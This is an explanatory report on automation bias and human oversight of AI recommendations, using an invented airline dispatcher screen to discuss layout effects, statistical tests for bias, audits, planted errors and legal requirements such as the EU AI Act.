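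The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The chance that wrong advice overturns a right answer must therefore be higher. However, nobody estimated the images twice without AI. Two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart will differ somewhat anyway, so a few of the experts' 38 changes may have been ordinary variation near the threshold.

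Harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280. The errors in these cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But they did not test the difference in error size for significance, and each average is based on only 19 estimates that varied widely. The difference is about 1.3 standard errors by a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

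Their evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is somewhat stronger. On a scale from 0 to 1, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). More experienced people relied on the AI less. The scale is flawed because it measures the size of a change but not its direction. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI say 60% and then says 30% has moved away from the advice, yet scores 0.25. In a separate regression that avoids this problem, the AI's advice also had more weight under the countdown.

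Other studies that Rosbach and colleagues review had mixed results on deadlines, and some found that people relied less on automation when time was short. A ten-second timer also differs from a normal working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that productivity targets and repeated experience of helpful output turn scrutiny into routine acceptance, because questioning the system starts to take more effort than it seems worth. His article is an opinion piece, though he draws on his own experiments, in which people who had come to rely on an assistant later missed even obvious errors.

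An airline that rates its dispatchers by how many flights they handle gives them an incentive to skip checking the radar. No sequence of screens will fully offset that incentive. The airline would have to count checking as part of the work and have enough staff to do it.

### Warnings, responsibility and training

Telling people to be careful is easier than redesigning their work. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) tested two ways of doing this with the hiring dashboard described earlier. Their 93 participants, two tasks and planted errors match those of Malin and colleagues, so the two papers almost certainly report the same experiment and aren't independent evidence.

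One group read that similar systems had made errors and that checking the dashboard's assessments was essential. Another read that European data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A control group read only how the dashboard worked. Separately, half of the participants saw one overall matching score for each applicant, while the others saw ratings of education, abilities and personality.

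| Measure | Effect on checking | Effect on the number of suitable applicants chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about errors | More on some measures | None found |
| Reminder of responsibility | None found | None found |
| Separate ratings instead of one score | More time on the overview page only | None found |

In the first task, participants who had read the warning opened an average of 15 detailed pages, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds in the control group. But they didn't spend more time on the applicants' main profiles in either task. With so many measures of checking, a few could also differ by chance. All groups chose more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, which left little room for improvement.

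People who had read the warning also rated their own decisions higher (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72), although those decisions were no better. If an airline asked its dispatchers whether a warning had helped, they might therefore say yes even if they were choosing just as many bad routes. The paper's abstract recommends warnings and less condensed data to improve decisions, which goes further than these results support.

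The reminder of responsibility may have failed because people in an experiment already expect somebody to judge them. Kupfer and colleagues cite flight-simulator research by Skitka in which people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They also cite research in which performance improved when people had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer only for the outcome. These findings favour a supervisor who asks the dispatcher what she looked at, whether the outcome was good or bad. A supervisor who calls only when there has been a delay teaches her to choose whatever she can most easily defend, which is often the system's route.

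Training works better if people experience the system's mistakes. Kupfer and colleagues describe process-control studies, including some by Manzey, in which people who encountered errors during training relied less on the system afterwards. In Skitka's simulator, explaining the errors in words reduced commission errors but not omission errors. An airline could simulate some storms for which the system recommends a bad route and others in which it misses a hazard, then show the dispatcher what she overlooked. It should mix these with many correct recommendations, or she may learn to reject the system in general instead of learning to recognise a bad route.

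Kupfer and colleagues also suggest occasionally planting deliberate errors in the working system and pointing them out if people miss them. When aircraft are flying, this is safe only if the software stops the planted route before it reaches a cockpit. Even then, it takes up attention that people may need for a real storm, so most of these exercises are better done in the simulator.

### How friction becomes routine

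Most forcing experiments end before their participants can get used to the extra step. The meal experiment had 26 questions and took about 15 minutes, but a dispatcher might record a first answer several thousand times a year. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, people refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, and a request for a provisional route could lose its effect in the same way.

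She could, for instance, click the top route every time to make the recommendation appear, or learn which routes the system tends to recommend and enter those to avoid explaining disagreements. The log would then show independent judgements that she never made. This is worse than having no record, because a manager would take the high rate of agreement as evidence that the system is sound.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that constant human watchfulness is an unreliable way to keep medical AI safe. Designers can partly allow for this by asking for careful checking less often and where it is more likely to matter.

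### Checking every case or only some

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholson Price to rely less on clinicians to supervise every use of an AI system. Developers would test how well the system performs with minimal supervision, and experts would audit random samples once it is on the market.

A random audit estimates how often the system is wrong but does little to stop individual errors. If 100 of 1,000 recommended routes are bad and an airline checks 100 at random, it will find about ten bad ones. It can then infer an error rate of roughly 5% to 17%, but the other 90 or so bad routes still go to the cockpit. This may be acceptable for a system whose mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. An airline that wants to prevent bad routes has to target its checks instead of choosing routes at random.

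One way to choose which recommendations need more checking is to select those where the dispatcher and the system disagree. Suppose she picks the best route in 80 of 100 storms and the system picks it in 90. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, and that when both are wrong, they pick the same wrong route half the time.

| Outcome | Storms |
|---|---|
| Both pick the best route | 72 |
| Only the system picks it | 18 |
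| Only the dispatcher picks it | 8 |
| Both pick the same wrong route | 1 |
| Each picks a different wrong route | 1 |

She and the system disagree in 27 of the 100 storms. If she keeps her own answer every time, as the radiologists nearly did, the best route goes out in 80 storms. If she always accepts the system's answer, it goes out in 90. Either way, one of them contributes nothing. In 26 of the 27 disagreements, one of them has the best route. If a careful second look finds it in 22 of those, the total rises to 94. She can reach that total by checking the 27 storms closely and spending very little time on the other 73.

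This works only if she reaches her first answer independently, because her agreement is much weaker evidence if she has already seen North on the screen. The assumption that their errors are unrelated is also optimistic, since she and the system may both rely on the same outdated forecast. They would then agree on the same wrong route more often than once in 100 storms, and no disagreement would reveal the error. The airline therefore also needs to check a random sample of agreements and every storm of a type that the system is known to handle badly.

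### A sequence for the dispatcher

For a storm that leaves her several minutes, the screen could work as follows:

1. The radar, winds and fuel appear first, followed by the three routes in the same type and in random order. Nothing shows which one the system prefers.
2. She selects a route or "not sure". This takes one click, and the software saves it with the time.
3. The system's choice appears, with the forecast it used and any newer data it left out.
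4. If the two choices match, she confirms the route and sends it. In a random tenth of these cases, and in all fast-changing storms, the screen first asks her to compare the route with the latest radar image.
5. If they differ, both routes appear side by side, in random positions, with the evidence on which they differ most. Neither is preselected, and keeping her answer takes as many clicks as changing it. Whichever she chooses, she notes the fact that decided it.

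The last step is meant to avoid both anchors, but she still knows which route was hers. If the log shows that she almost never changes her mind, the airline could send the disagreements to a second dispatcher without telling him which route came from the system. He would then not be defending his own answer or deferring to the machine. No experiment described here tested this arrangement, and it requires a colleague with time to spare.

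When an aircraft has to turn within a minute or two, asking the dispatcher for her own answer first could use up the time she needs to check anything. The screen should then show the recommendation and the latest radar together from the start, and record that she had no chance to answer first. This exception makes sense only if the system does better than a hurried dispatcher in such storms. If it doesn't, the safer first step is the holding plan the airline and crew agreed on before departure.

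## Testing a screen for layout bias

Most of the experiments on order, colour, defaults and timing used students, shoppers or online workers, so an airline can't look up how much its screen sways its dispatchers. It can measure this in a simulator with a few dozen past storms. The method is similar to that of the fingerprint experiments, in which the same pair of prints appeared at different places on the list.

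### Setting up the test

1. List every cue that could favour a route. On the green screen, North comes first, has larger type and a coloured background, starts out selected and takes one click fewer. The list should also include cues that nobody intended, such as a map that opens centred on one route.
2. Hold the content fixed. Every version shows the same minutes, kilograms and miles for the same storm.
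3. Randomise one cue at a time and move it between routes. If North always has the green panel, nobody can separate the effect of the panel from the merits of flying north.
4. Include storms for which the system recommends a bad route.
5. Use working dispatchers, with their usual time limits, other flights and ringing telephones.
6. Write down the main measure, the number of decisions and the result that would lead to a change before anyone sees the data.

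Some of these measures need a right answer to compare decisions against. A panel of experienced dispatchers can supply one by agreeing on the best route for each storm, without a deadline and without seeing the system's choice. The panel should use only the information available when the route had to be chosen, because a sound decision can still turn out badly if the storm changes course.

Including more storms with bad recommendations makes the measured catch rate more precise, but it may also make dispatchers more suspicious than they are at work. If the system is wrong in 5% of real cases, 600 decisions at that rate include only 30 errors, and a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. Raising the share of errors to 30% cuts that margin to about 7 points. The airline could also test a smaller group at the real rate to see whether they catch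 a smaller share of the errors.

Research on reliance offers little guidance about experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used lay people or online workers. Regulators ask for participants who better represent the actual users. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions, includes usability tests with representative operators and a measure of their reaction times. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) also ties safety to the intended users and their work environment.

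The last step protects the airline from mistaking chance results for real effects. Testing eight cues on five measures means making 40 comparisons, and about two will look significant by chance even if the layout has no effect. In *Human review*, the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, similarly tells organisations to document the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance for error when people review AI decisions.

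### A test of 600 decisions

In this invented example, 20 dispatchers each handle the same 30 storms. For each storm, the screen shows three routes in identical type, with none recommended or selected. Software shuffles the routes so that each dispatcher sees the best one on top in ten storms and lower down in the other 20. The ten storms vary by dispatcher.

The dispatchers choose the top route 258 times, or 43%. Without a position effect, the top place would get a third of the choices, because shuffling puts good and bad routes there equally often. The standard error, the typical size of chance variation around a third, is √(⅓ × ⅔ / 600), or about 1.9 points. The result is therefore about five standard errors too high:

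z = (0.430 − 0.333) / 0.0192 ≈ 5.0

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 conventionally counts as significant, because chance alone produces a value that far from zero about one time in 20.

| Place of the best route | Decisions | Best route chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| Lower | 400 | 244 | 61% |

Dispatchers chose the best route 17 percentage points less often when it was below the top position. A simple 95% interval for that difference is about 9.5 to 24.5 points. In the 400 decisions where the best route was lower down, dispatchers chose an inferior route at the top 102 times and an inferior route further down 54 times. Without a position effect, those 156 mistakes would have split roughly evenly.

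The airline should expect to gain less than 17 points by removing the bias, because some of the 156 successes came from dispatchers who took the top route without reading it and happened to be right. Suppose dispatchers do this in 17% of storms and otherwise choose the best route about 73% of the time, wherever it is. Those rates would produce the 78% and the 61%. If dispatchers read every route, they would choose the best one in about 73% of storms, compared with 67% in the test, a gain of about 7 points.

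### Repeated decisions by the same person

The z of 5.0 treats the 600 decisions as independent, but they came from only 20 people. A dispatcher who habitually takes the top route will do so again and again, so her thirtieth decision adds less information than a first decision by someone new. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per person, and ρ is the within-person correlation, which is above zero if two decisions by the same person tend to be more alike than two by different people. With 30 decisions per person and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. The 600 decisions therefore provide about as much information as 245 independent ones, and z falls to 5.0/√2.45, or about 3.2.

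The same correction would widen the interval around the 17 points to roughly 5 to 29. That may be too cautious, because each dispatcher saw the best route in both places, so differences in general skill largely cancel out, though differences in how strongly placement affects each dispatcher do not.

Even a modest correlation can change the conclusion. If ρ were 0.20, the design effect would be 6.8 and z would be about 1.9, just short of significance. An analyst can avoid guessing ρ by calculating each dispatcher's share of top choices and testing whether the 20 shares average more than a third. The shares also show whether everyone favours the top slightly or a few people favour it strongly. Hasan and Trueblood found large individual differences of this kind with their highlighted laptops.

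### Planning the size of the test

The airline first has to decide how small a bias it wants to detect. If p₀ is the share of top choices without a bias (one third) and p₁ is the share with the smallest bias that matters, the number of independent decisions it needs is

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a bias of the chosen size. Multiplying n by the design effect gives the number of decisions the airline must collect.

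| Rise in top choices | Independent decisions | Decisions with a design effect of 2.45 | Dispatchers making 30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 180 | 441 | about 15 |
| 5 points | 711 | 1,742 | about 58 |
| 3 points | 1,962 | 4,806 | about 160 |

Recruiting more dispatchers helps more than giving the same dispatchers more storms. If the 20 dispatchers made 60 decisions each, the test would be equivalent to 304 independent decisions instead of 245. With 40 dispatchers making 30 each, it would be equivalent to 490. An airline with only 12 dispatchers could never get beyond 240, however many storms it showed them, so it could reliably detect only a bias of about nine points or more.

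A conventional usability test with a dozen people can reveal that dispatchers mistake one button for another, which the airline should fix even if it happens only once. But a test that small would not detect a shift of five points in their choices.

### Testing two cues together

Two cues can have a larger effect together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose the screen labels one route "recommended", and the airline collects 600 decisions in which that route is bad. It randomly assigns 150 decisions to each of four layouts. The table gives the share of bad recommendations that dispatchers accept.

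| Place of the recommended route | Plain background | Green panel |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 20% | 30% |
| First | 26% | 46% |

On their own, first place adds 6 points and the green panel adds 10. Together they add 26, and the 10 points beyond their sum are called an interaction. An airline that tested each cue only separately would expect dispatchers to accept 36% of bad routes, when they actually accept 46% with both cues present.

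The panel adds 15 points on average across both places, with a margin of about 7 either way. The interaction of 10 points has a margin of about 14, so it could easily be zero. Its standard error is twice as large because it compares two differences, so estimating it as precisely as the panel's average effect would take four times as many decisions. Repeated decisions by the same people would widen both margins. An airline that can't run a test that large can still compare the exact screen it plans to launch with the plain one. In the example, that comparison is 46% against 20%, though it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each cue.

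### Why agreement and accuracy mislead

An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites this figure and says such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about how independently the officers judge. The agreement rate alone can't show how much of it comes from independent judgment.

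Accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose two dispatchers each review 1,000 recommendations from a system that is right 95% of the time. One accepts them all, while the other catches 30 of the 50 errors and finds the right route each time, but also rejects 40 good recommendations.

| Measure | Accepts everything | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 100% | 93% |
| Correct decisions | 95% | 94% |
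| Errors caught | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Wrongful overrides | 0 of 950 | 40 of 950 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | Undefined | 1.98 |
| Decision threshold (c) | Undefined | −0.74 |

The dispatcher who adds nothing scores better on both agreement and accuracy. The error-catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that a reviewer rejects) and the wrongful override rate (the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects) measure what each dispatcher contributes. The other dispatcher prevents 30 bad routes but makes 40 unnecessary changes. This is worthwhile if a bad route does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as an unnecessary change.

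Both rates are necessary because someone who rejects everything catches every error. The measures d′ and c combine the two rates, but they are undefined for the first dispatcher because z(1) is infinite. A common fix is to add half a case to each count, but here that would give her a d′ of about 0.9 even though she checked nothing. The airline should therefore always report the raw counts too.

### Measuring changes of mind

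If dispatchers record a route before they see the system's choice, an evaluator can also see when they change their minds after seeing it. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures of this. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the system's answer when their first answer was wrong and the system's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the system's was wrong.

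In the earlier invented set of 100 storms, only the system had the best route in 18 and only the dispatcher had it in eight. Suppose she switches in nine of the 18 and keeps her own route in six of the eight. Her relative AI reliance is 50% and her relative self-reliance is 75%. She ends up with the best route in 87 storms, including the 72 in which both already had it. If she had always switched, she would have had the best route in 90 storms, with a relative self-reliance of zero.

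*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits lost performance into two parts by comparing a real person with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but always picks the right occasions. The dispatcher followed the system in 11 of the 26 storms in which only one of them was right. If the evidence was good enough to show who was right each time, an ideal dispatcher who followed it 11 times would have got 91 storms right, and one who followed it 18 times would have got 98. So she got seven fewer storms right because she relied on the system too little, and four fewer because she chose the wrong occasions. A layout that made it easier to switch might recover the seven, but recovering the four would require better evidence or more skill at reading it.

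Researchers don't all count over-reliance the same way. Suppose a dispatcher first picks a bad route, sees the system recommend the same one and keeps it. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the traditional method counts this as over-reliance, while the method behind relative AI reliance leaves it out. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that it is left out because nobody can infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. An airline comparing its results with published ones therefore has to check how over-reliance was defined as well as the percentage.

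Asking dispatchers for a first answer also changes the task, because it makes them think through the problem before they see the recommendation, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used this two-step method. If the airline's real screen shows the recommendation immediately, the test no longer matches how dispatchers work. The airline could instead give some dispatchers the same storms without AI and compare the two groups. That comparison can't show when individuals changed their minds, but it does show how often the group with AI accepts bad routes that people would have avoided unaided.

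### Monitoring the screen in use

A position effect is unusually easy to monitor if the live screen shuffles the routes. If position has no effect, dispatchers should choose whichever route is on top about a third of the time, so nobody has to work out which route was best. The software only has to store the order with each decision. Suppose 50 dispatchers make 20 decisions each in a month. With a ρ of 0.05, that share should stay between about 29% and 37% each month. A single month just outside that range may be chance, but several in a row would be worth investigating.

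Decision times are harder to interpret. If the median falls from 40 seconds to 15, dispatchers may have stopped checking, or a clearer screen may have made checking faster. Times are more useful when the airline compares those for good recommendations with those for bad ones. In the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students who caught the wrong diagnosis slowed down. If dispatchers accept bad routes as quickly as good ones, they probably haven't noticed anything unusual.

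The airline also has to review some decisions afterwards to find errors that nobody caught. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a set share of logged decisions, such as 10%, and including different kinds of outcome, since a sample of overrides alone would contain no accepted errors. In its 2025 paper, the EDPS also recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. The airline must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose it reviews half of 200 fast-changing storms and finds 15 accepted errors, and reviews 40 of 800 calm ones and finds one. The raw rate is 16 in 140, or 11%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimated 30 errors in the fast-changing storms and 20 in the calm ones, or 5% of all 1,000 storms.

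Override rates also need careful interpretation, because they can change even if the reviewers don't. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, treats how often people reject the algorithm's outcome as a starting point for further investigation. Suppose a dispatcher accepts 80% of correct recommendations and 20% of wrong ones. When the system is right 90% of the time, she overrides 26% of all recommendations. If an update raises the system's accuracy to 95%, she overrides 23%.

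Monitoring can itself discourage people from disagreeing with an algorithm. The Dutch authority describes a profiling system in Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the software recorded every change they made. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes.

### Planted test cases

Real errors may be too rare or too hard to confirm to calculate a monthly catch rate. Airport security has a similar problem because few bags contain weapons. Many airports use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs into the images of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require it and that it also helps identify officers who detect too few threats. They warn that some of the images look unrealistic,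 which could reduce the method's value. An officer who recognises an image as fake may score well without being good at finding real weapons.

An airline could plant bad recommendations in the same way. The Dutch authority and the ICO suggest this kind of "mystery shopping" for people who review algorithms. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly, but only when they don't harm operators' performance or affect the people whose cases are under review. That rules out most planting during live storms, when a false problem would distract dispatchers from real aircraft. Short simulator sessions at the start of a shift avoid that risk, though people tend to be more alert when they know they're in a simulator.

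The airline should tell dispatchers that it plants errors, what it does with the results and who sees them, but not when an error will appear. It should also tell them immediately afterwards what they missed, as happens with airport officers. The airline has to plant errors infrequently, because adding one per 100 cases to a system that is already wrong once in 100 would make it seem wrong twice as often as it is.

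Small samples are a good reason not to rank individuals. If a dispatcher catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A team that catches 144 of 240 also has a rate of 60%, but the margin of error is about six points, which is precise enough to judge the screen.

### Redesigns and triggers for change

Earlier test results may no longer apply after a redesign. A new font may enlarge one route's name, or an update may make the system's mistakes harder to spot. The EDPS checklist includes re-evaluating human oversight whenever the system changes. Comparing the months before and after a redesign can mislead, since a screen launched in June will be used during more thunderstorms than the one it replaced. The airline can avoid this by keeping a random tenth of decisions on the old screen for a few weeks, unless the old screen has a known hazard. It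 can also repeat the simulator test, using new storms of similar difficulty because dispatchers may remember the old ones.

The airline should decide what it will do about each possible result before it collects the data. The figures in this table are examples, since the right ones depend on how much harm a bad route can do.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The interval for the loss when the best route is lower lies entirely above 3 points | Change the layout and test again |
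| The interval includes 3 points | Collect more decisions, using the plainer layout meanwhile |
| The interval lies entirely below 3 points | Keep the layout and continue monitoring |
| The top place gets more than 37% of choices for three months in a row | Check that the shuffle works, then look for changes in the screen or the workload |
| The team catches fewer than half of the planted errors | Stop counting the dispatcher's review as the main safeguard until a retest improves |

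In the 600-decision test, even the wider interval of 5 to 29 points lies above 3 points, so the airline would change the screen. It could start by making the routes easier to read in the time available, since shuffling has already spread the bias evenly between them. An airline that looked only for statistical significance might also redesign a screen over a loss of one point, because it had collected enough decisions to detect so small a loss.

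If the catch rate stays low after a redesign, the dispatchers may be too busy or the errors may be too hard to see. In either case, further changes to colours and buttons won't help much. The airline could add an automatic check that blocks any route passing within 25 miles of the storm on the latest radar image. The ICO also suggests keeping a manual process ready in case reviewers find a fault that casts doubt on the whole system.

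## Judging whether the reviewer has meaningful control

A dispatcher can do well on every test of layout bias and still have little say in where aircraft go. For example, she may catch most planted errors on a plain screen but have a supervisor who reverses nearly every override she makes. Meaningful human control, a phrase from a debate about weapons, therefore requires a fair screen, enough time, and the authority to act on what the reviewer sees.

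### From weapons to screens

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. It also argued that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't have meaningful control.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, Delft University of Technology, 2026) describes a moral argument behind the demand for meaningful control. A machine can't appreciate the worth of a human life, so letting it decide whom to kill shows disregard for the people it may kill. Adding a person answers this objection only if that person exercises moral judgement.

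In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that make the idea more precise and extend it beyond weapons. The first is tracking, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sums up as the system's behaviour responding to the human's reasons. The system, which includes the people who operate it, must also respond to the relevant facts of the situation. The second is tracing, which requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one designer or user of the system who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

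An airline can test tracking by changing one thing at a time. Suppose dispatchers send 60% of aircraft north when the green panel is on North. Moving the storm 15 miles closer to North lowers that share to 54%, while moving the green panel to South lowers it to 36%. A person approves every route, but the panel's position has four times the effect of the storm's, even though only the storm's position is a reason to avoid North.

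The log shows the dispatcher's name beside each route, which makes tracing look easier to satisfy than it is. The dispatcher may not know that the system ignored the newest radar image, or that the panel makes her readier to accept the system's choice. The designer knows about the panel but has never watched a busy dispatcher use it. The manager who bought the system saw only an accuracy figure. Each of them understands too little of what happened to answer for it. A layout test can help. If a manager has read that dispatchers accept ten more of every 100 wrong recommendations with the panel, and keeps it anyway, the manager can reasonably be asked to explain that decision.

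Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision. Software that blocks any route within 25 miles of a storm responds to a good reason, and the engineer who set the limit can answer for it. But if the airline claims that a dispatcher's review makes the system safe, an assessor has to look at what that dispatcher can do.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which incorporates changes up to July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to include suitable interface tools. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties.

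| What the law requires | Who is responsible | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can understand the system's abilities and limits | Provider | Where on the screen the limits appear |
| Reviewers can stay aware of automation bias | Provider | Whether the screen may encourage the bias |
| Reviewers can interpret the output correctly | Provider | Whether to show a score, a range or a plain list |
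| Reviewers can disregard, override or reverse the output | Provider | How much work that may take |
| Reviewers have competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | How many minutes each case gets |

A provider can build an oversight measure into the software or specify one for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer must follow the instructions for use. An assessor therefore has to examine both the screen and the manual. If the manual requires dispatchers to compare every route with the radar, their employer, as the deployer, has to make that possible.

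Neither article mentions order, size, colour or preselected options. A lawyer could still argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system through a screen that steers them towards its output, but would need evidence that the screen does this. The Act sets no limit on how large a position or default effect may be. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes, it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when a reviewer recognises automation bias.

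The duty concerning automation bias is narrow. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as a requirement that providers enable awareness of the bias. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since teaching Skitka's students about automation errors did not reduce their omission errors. A provider might add a training slide about automation bias and keep the green panel. That would probably satisfy a literal reading of the clause, although it might not satisfy the general duty to make effective oversight possible.

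The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check is much less useful if both reviewers see the same candidate at the top of the same list with the same score. Giving each reviewer the candidates in a different random order, without scores, would make them less likely to make the same mistake.

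These duties don't apply yet. The EU changed the timetable in a law called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The stand-alone group includes systems used in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, so the Act covers a hiring dashboard more clearly than it does the dispatcher's screen.

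A technical standard may fill some of the gaps before then. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards turn the Act's requirements into specifications that help providers show compliance. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, came out on 7 August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October. Its published contents list includes clauses on reaction times, overload, the override function and testing for automation bias. For remote biometric identification, it also lists interface requirements and ways to keep reviewers independent. The draft may still change, but if the final clause on testing requires providers to measure automation bias, it will go further than the Act's wording on awareness.

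### The American directive and military screens

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives them transparent feedback on the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

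A screen could meet all three requirements and still favour one target. For example, a display that names a single best option is easy to understand, and it can report its status and have a clearly marked off switch. In Rovira's experiment, this kind of display did the most harm when it was wrong. The directive also concerns weapon systems, so it may not cover planning software that only proposes targets to staff, even though the software's layout can influence which targets they approve.

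The time a reviewer has can matter more than the screen's layout. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, an Israeli system that produced lists of possible human targets in Gaza. +972 Magazine reported that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target before approving it, though the Israeli military disputed the magazine's account. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had no reasonable opportunity to check, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system by those who set up the work that way, not to automation bias. By the same reasoning, an airline that gives a dispatcher 20 seconds per reroute can't blame automation bias when she accepts a bad one.

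They also cite military research on dividing work between people and machines, in which designers assign moral decisions to particular stages of a mission. A person might set limits before the mission starts, when there is time to think, instead of approving each action during it. This is meant to give whoever must answer for a decision the authority, expertise, awareness of the situation and time to make it. The holding plan that the airline and crew agree on before departure follows the same principle.

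### Deferring after seeing the evidence

Most of the Delft paper is about what is wrong with a reviewer who looks at the evidence and follows the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when someone follows a system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, as the dispatcher does if she never opens the radar image. She shows strong automation bias if she sees the storm turning north, judges that South is better, and still sends North because the system is usually right.

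They treat the weak form as a kind of negligence. But evidence counts as available only if someone in the reviewer's role could find and recognise it with reasonable effort. If the airline puts the radar image behind four menus during the busiest hour of the shift, the reviewer is no longer negligent for failing to open it, and more of the responsibility falls on whoever designed the screen and the shift.

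The strong form involves deference, treating another's judgement as more authoritative than one's own simply because of its source. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this can undermine a person's autonomy in several ways. For example, a radiologist may believe that a lung growth needs investigation because it has spiky edges and the patient has smoked heavily, but discharge the patient when the software calls it benign. He acts against a belief he still holds. This argument applies only if he is confident in that belief. A radiologist who is unsure, and trusts the software more than himself, acts consistently when he follows it.

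When a reviewer is unsure, one consideration is whether her trust in the system still responds to evidence. A single mistake need not change her overall opinion of it. But if she keeps abandoning correct answers for the system's wrong ones and her trust never falls, there is reason to doubt that she is using her ability to revise her beliefs.

In their third argument, they put more of the blame on the organisation. A reviewer who has to write a long justification for each disagreement, and who rarely practises the task unaided, may stop seeing herself as someone entitled to decide. In that case, changing her attitude wouldn't be enough, because she has learned from her employer's rules that the system is in charge.

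Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the people affected by a decision are owed reasons that relate to their own case. "The system is usually right" is not such a reason, because it describes the system's record and leaves out the evidence in front of the reviewer. They even suggest that an error made by a reviewer who defers to the system on that basis is more troubling than the same error by a machine with full authority, since the reviewer was there to prevent it.

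Experimental evidence shows that people sometimes follow advice against their own assessment. The paper describes a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players had to decide whether to cooperate with someone. Among players who had judged that the other player was very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from an expert.

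It is harder to settle whether all such deference is a mistake. In the earlier invented set of 100 storms, the dispatcher does better by always deferring than by always trusting herself. An observer could still accuse her of strong automation bias in the eight storms where only she had the best route. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they can't verify. But they also judge whether trust was well calibrated by whether the decisions turned out right, which risks treating sensible deference as bias whenever it fails.

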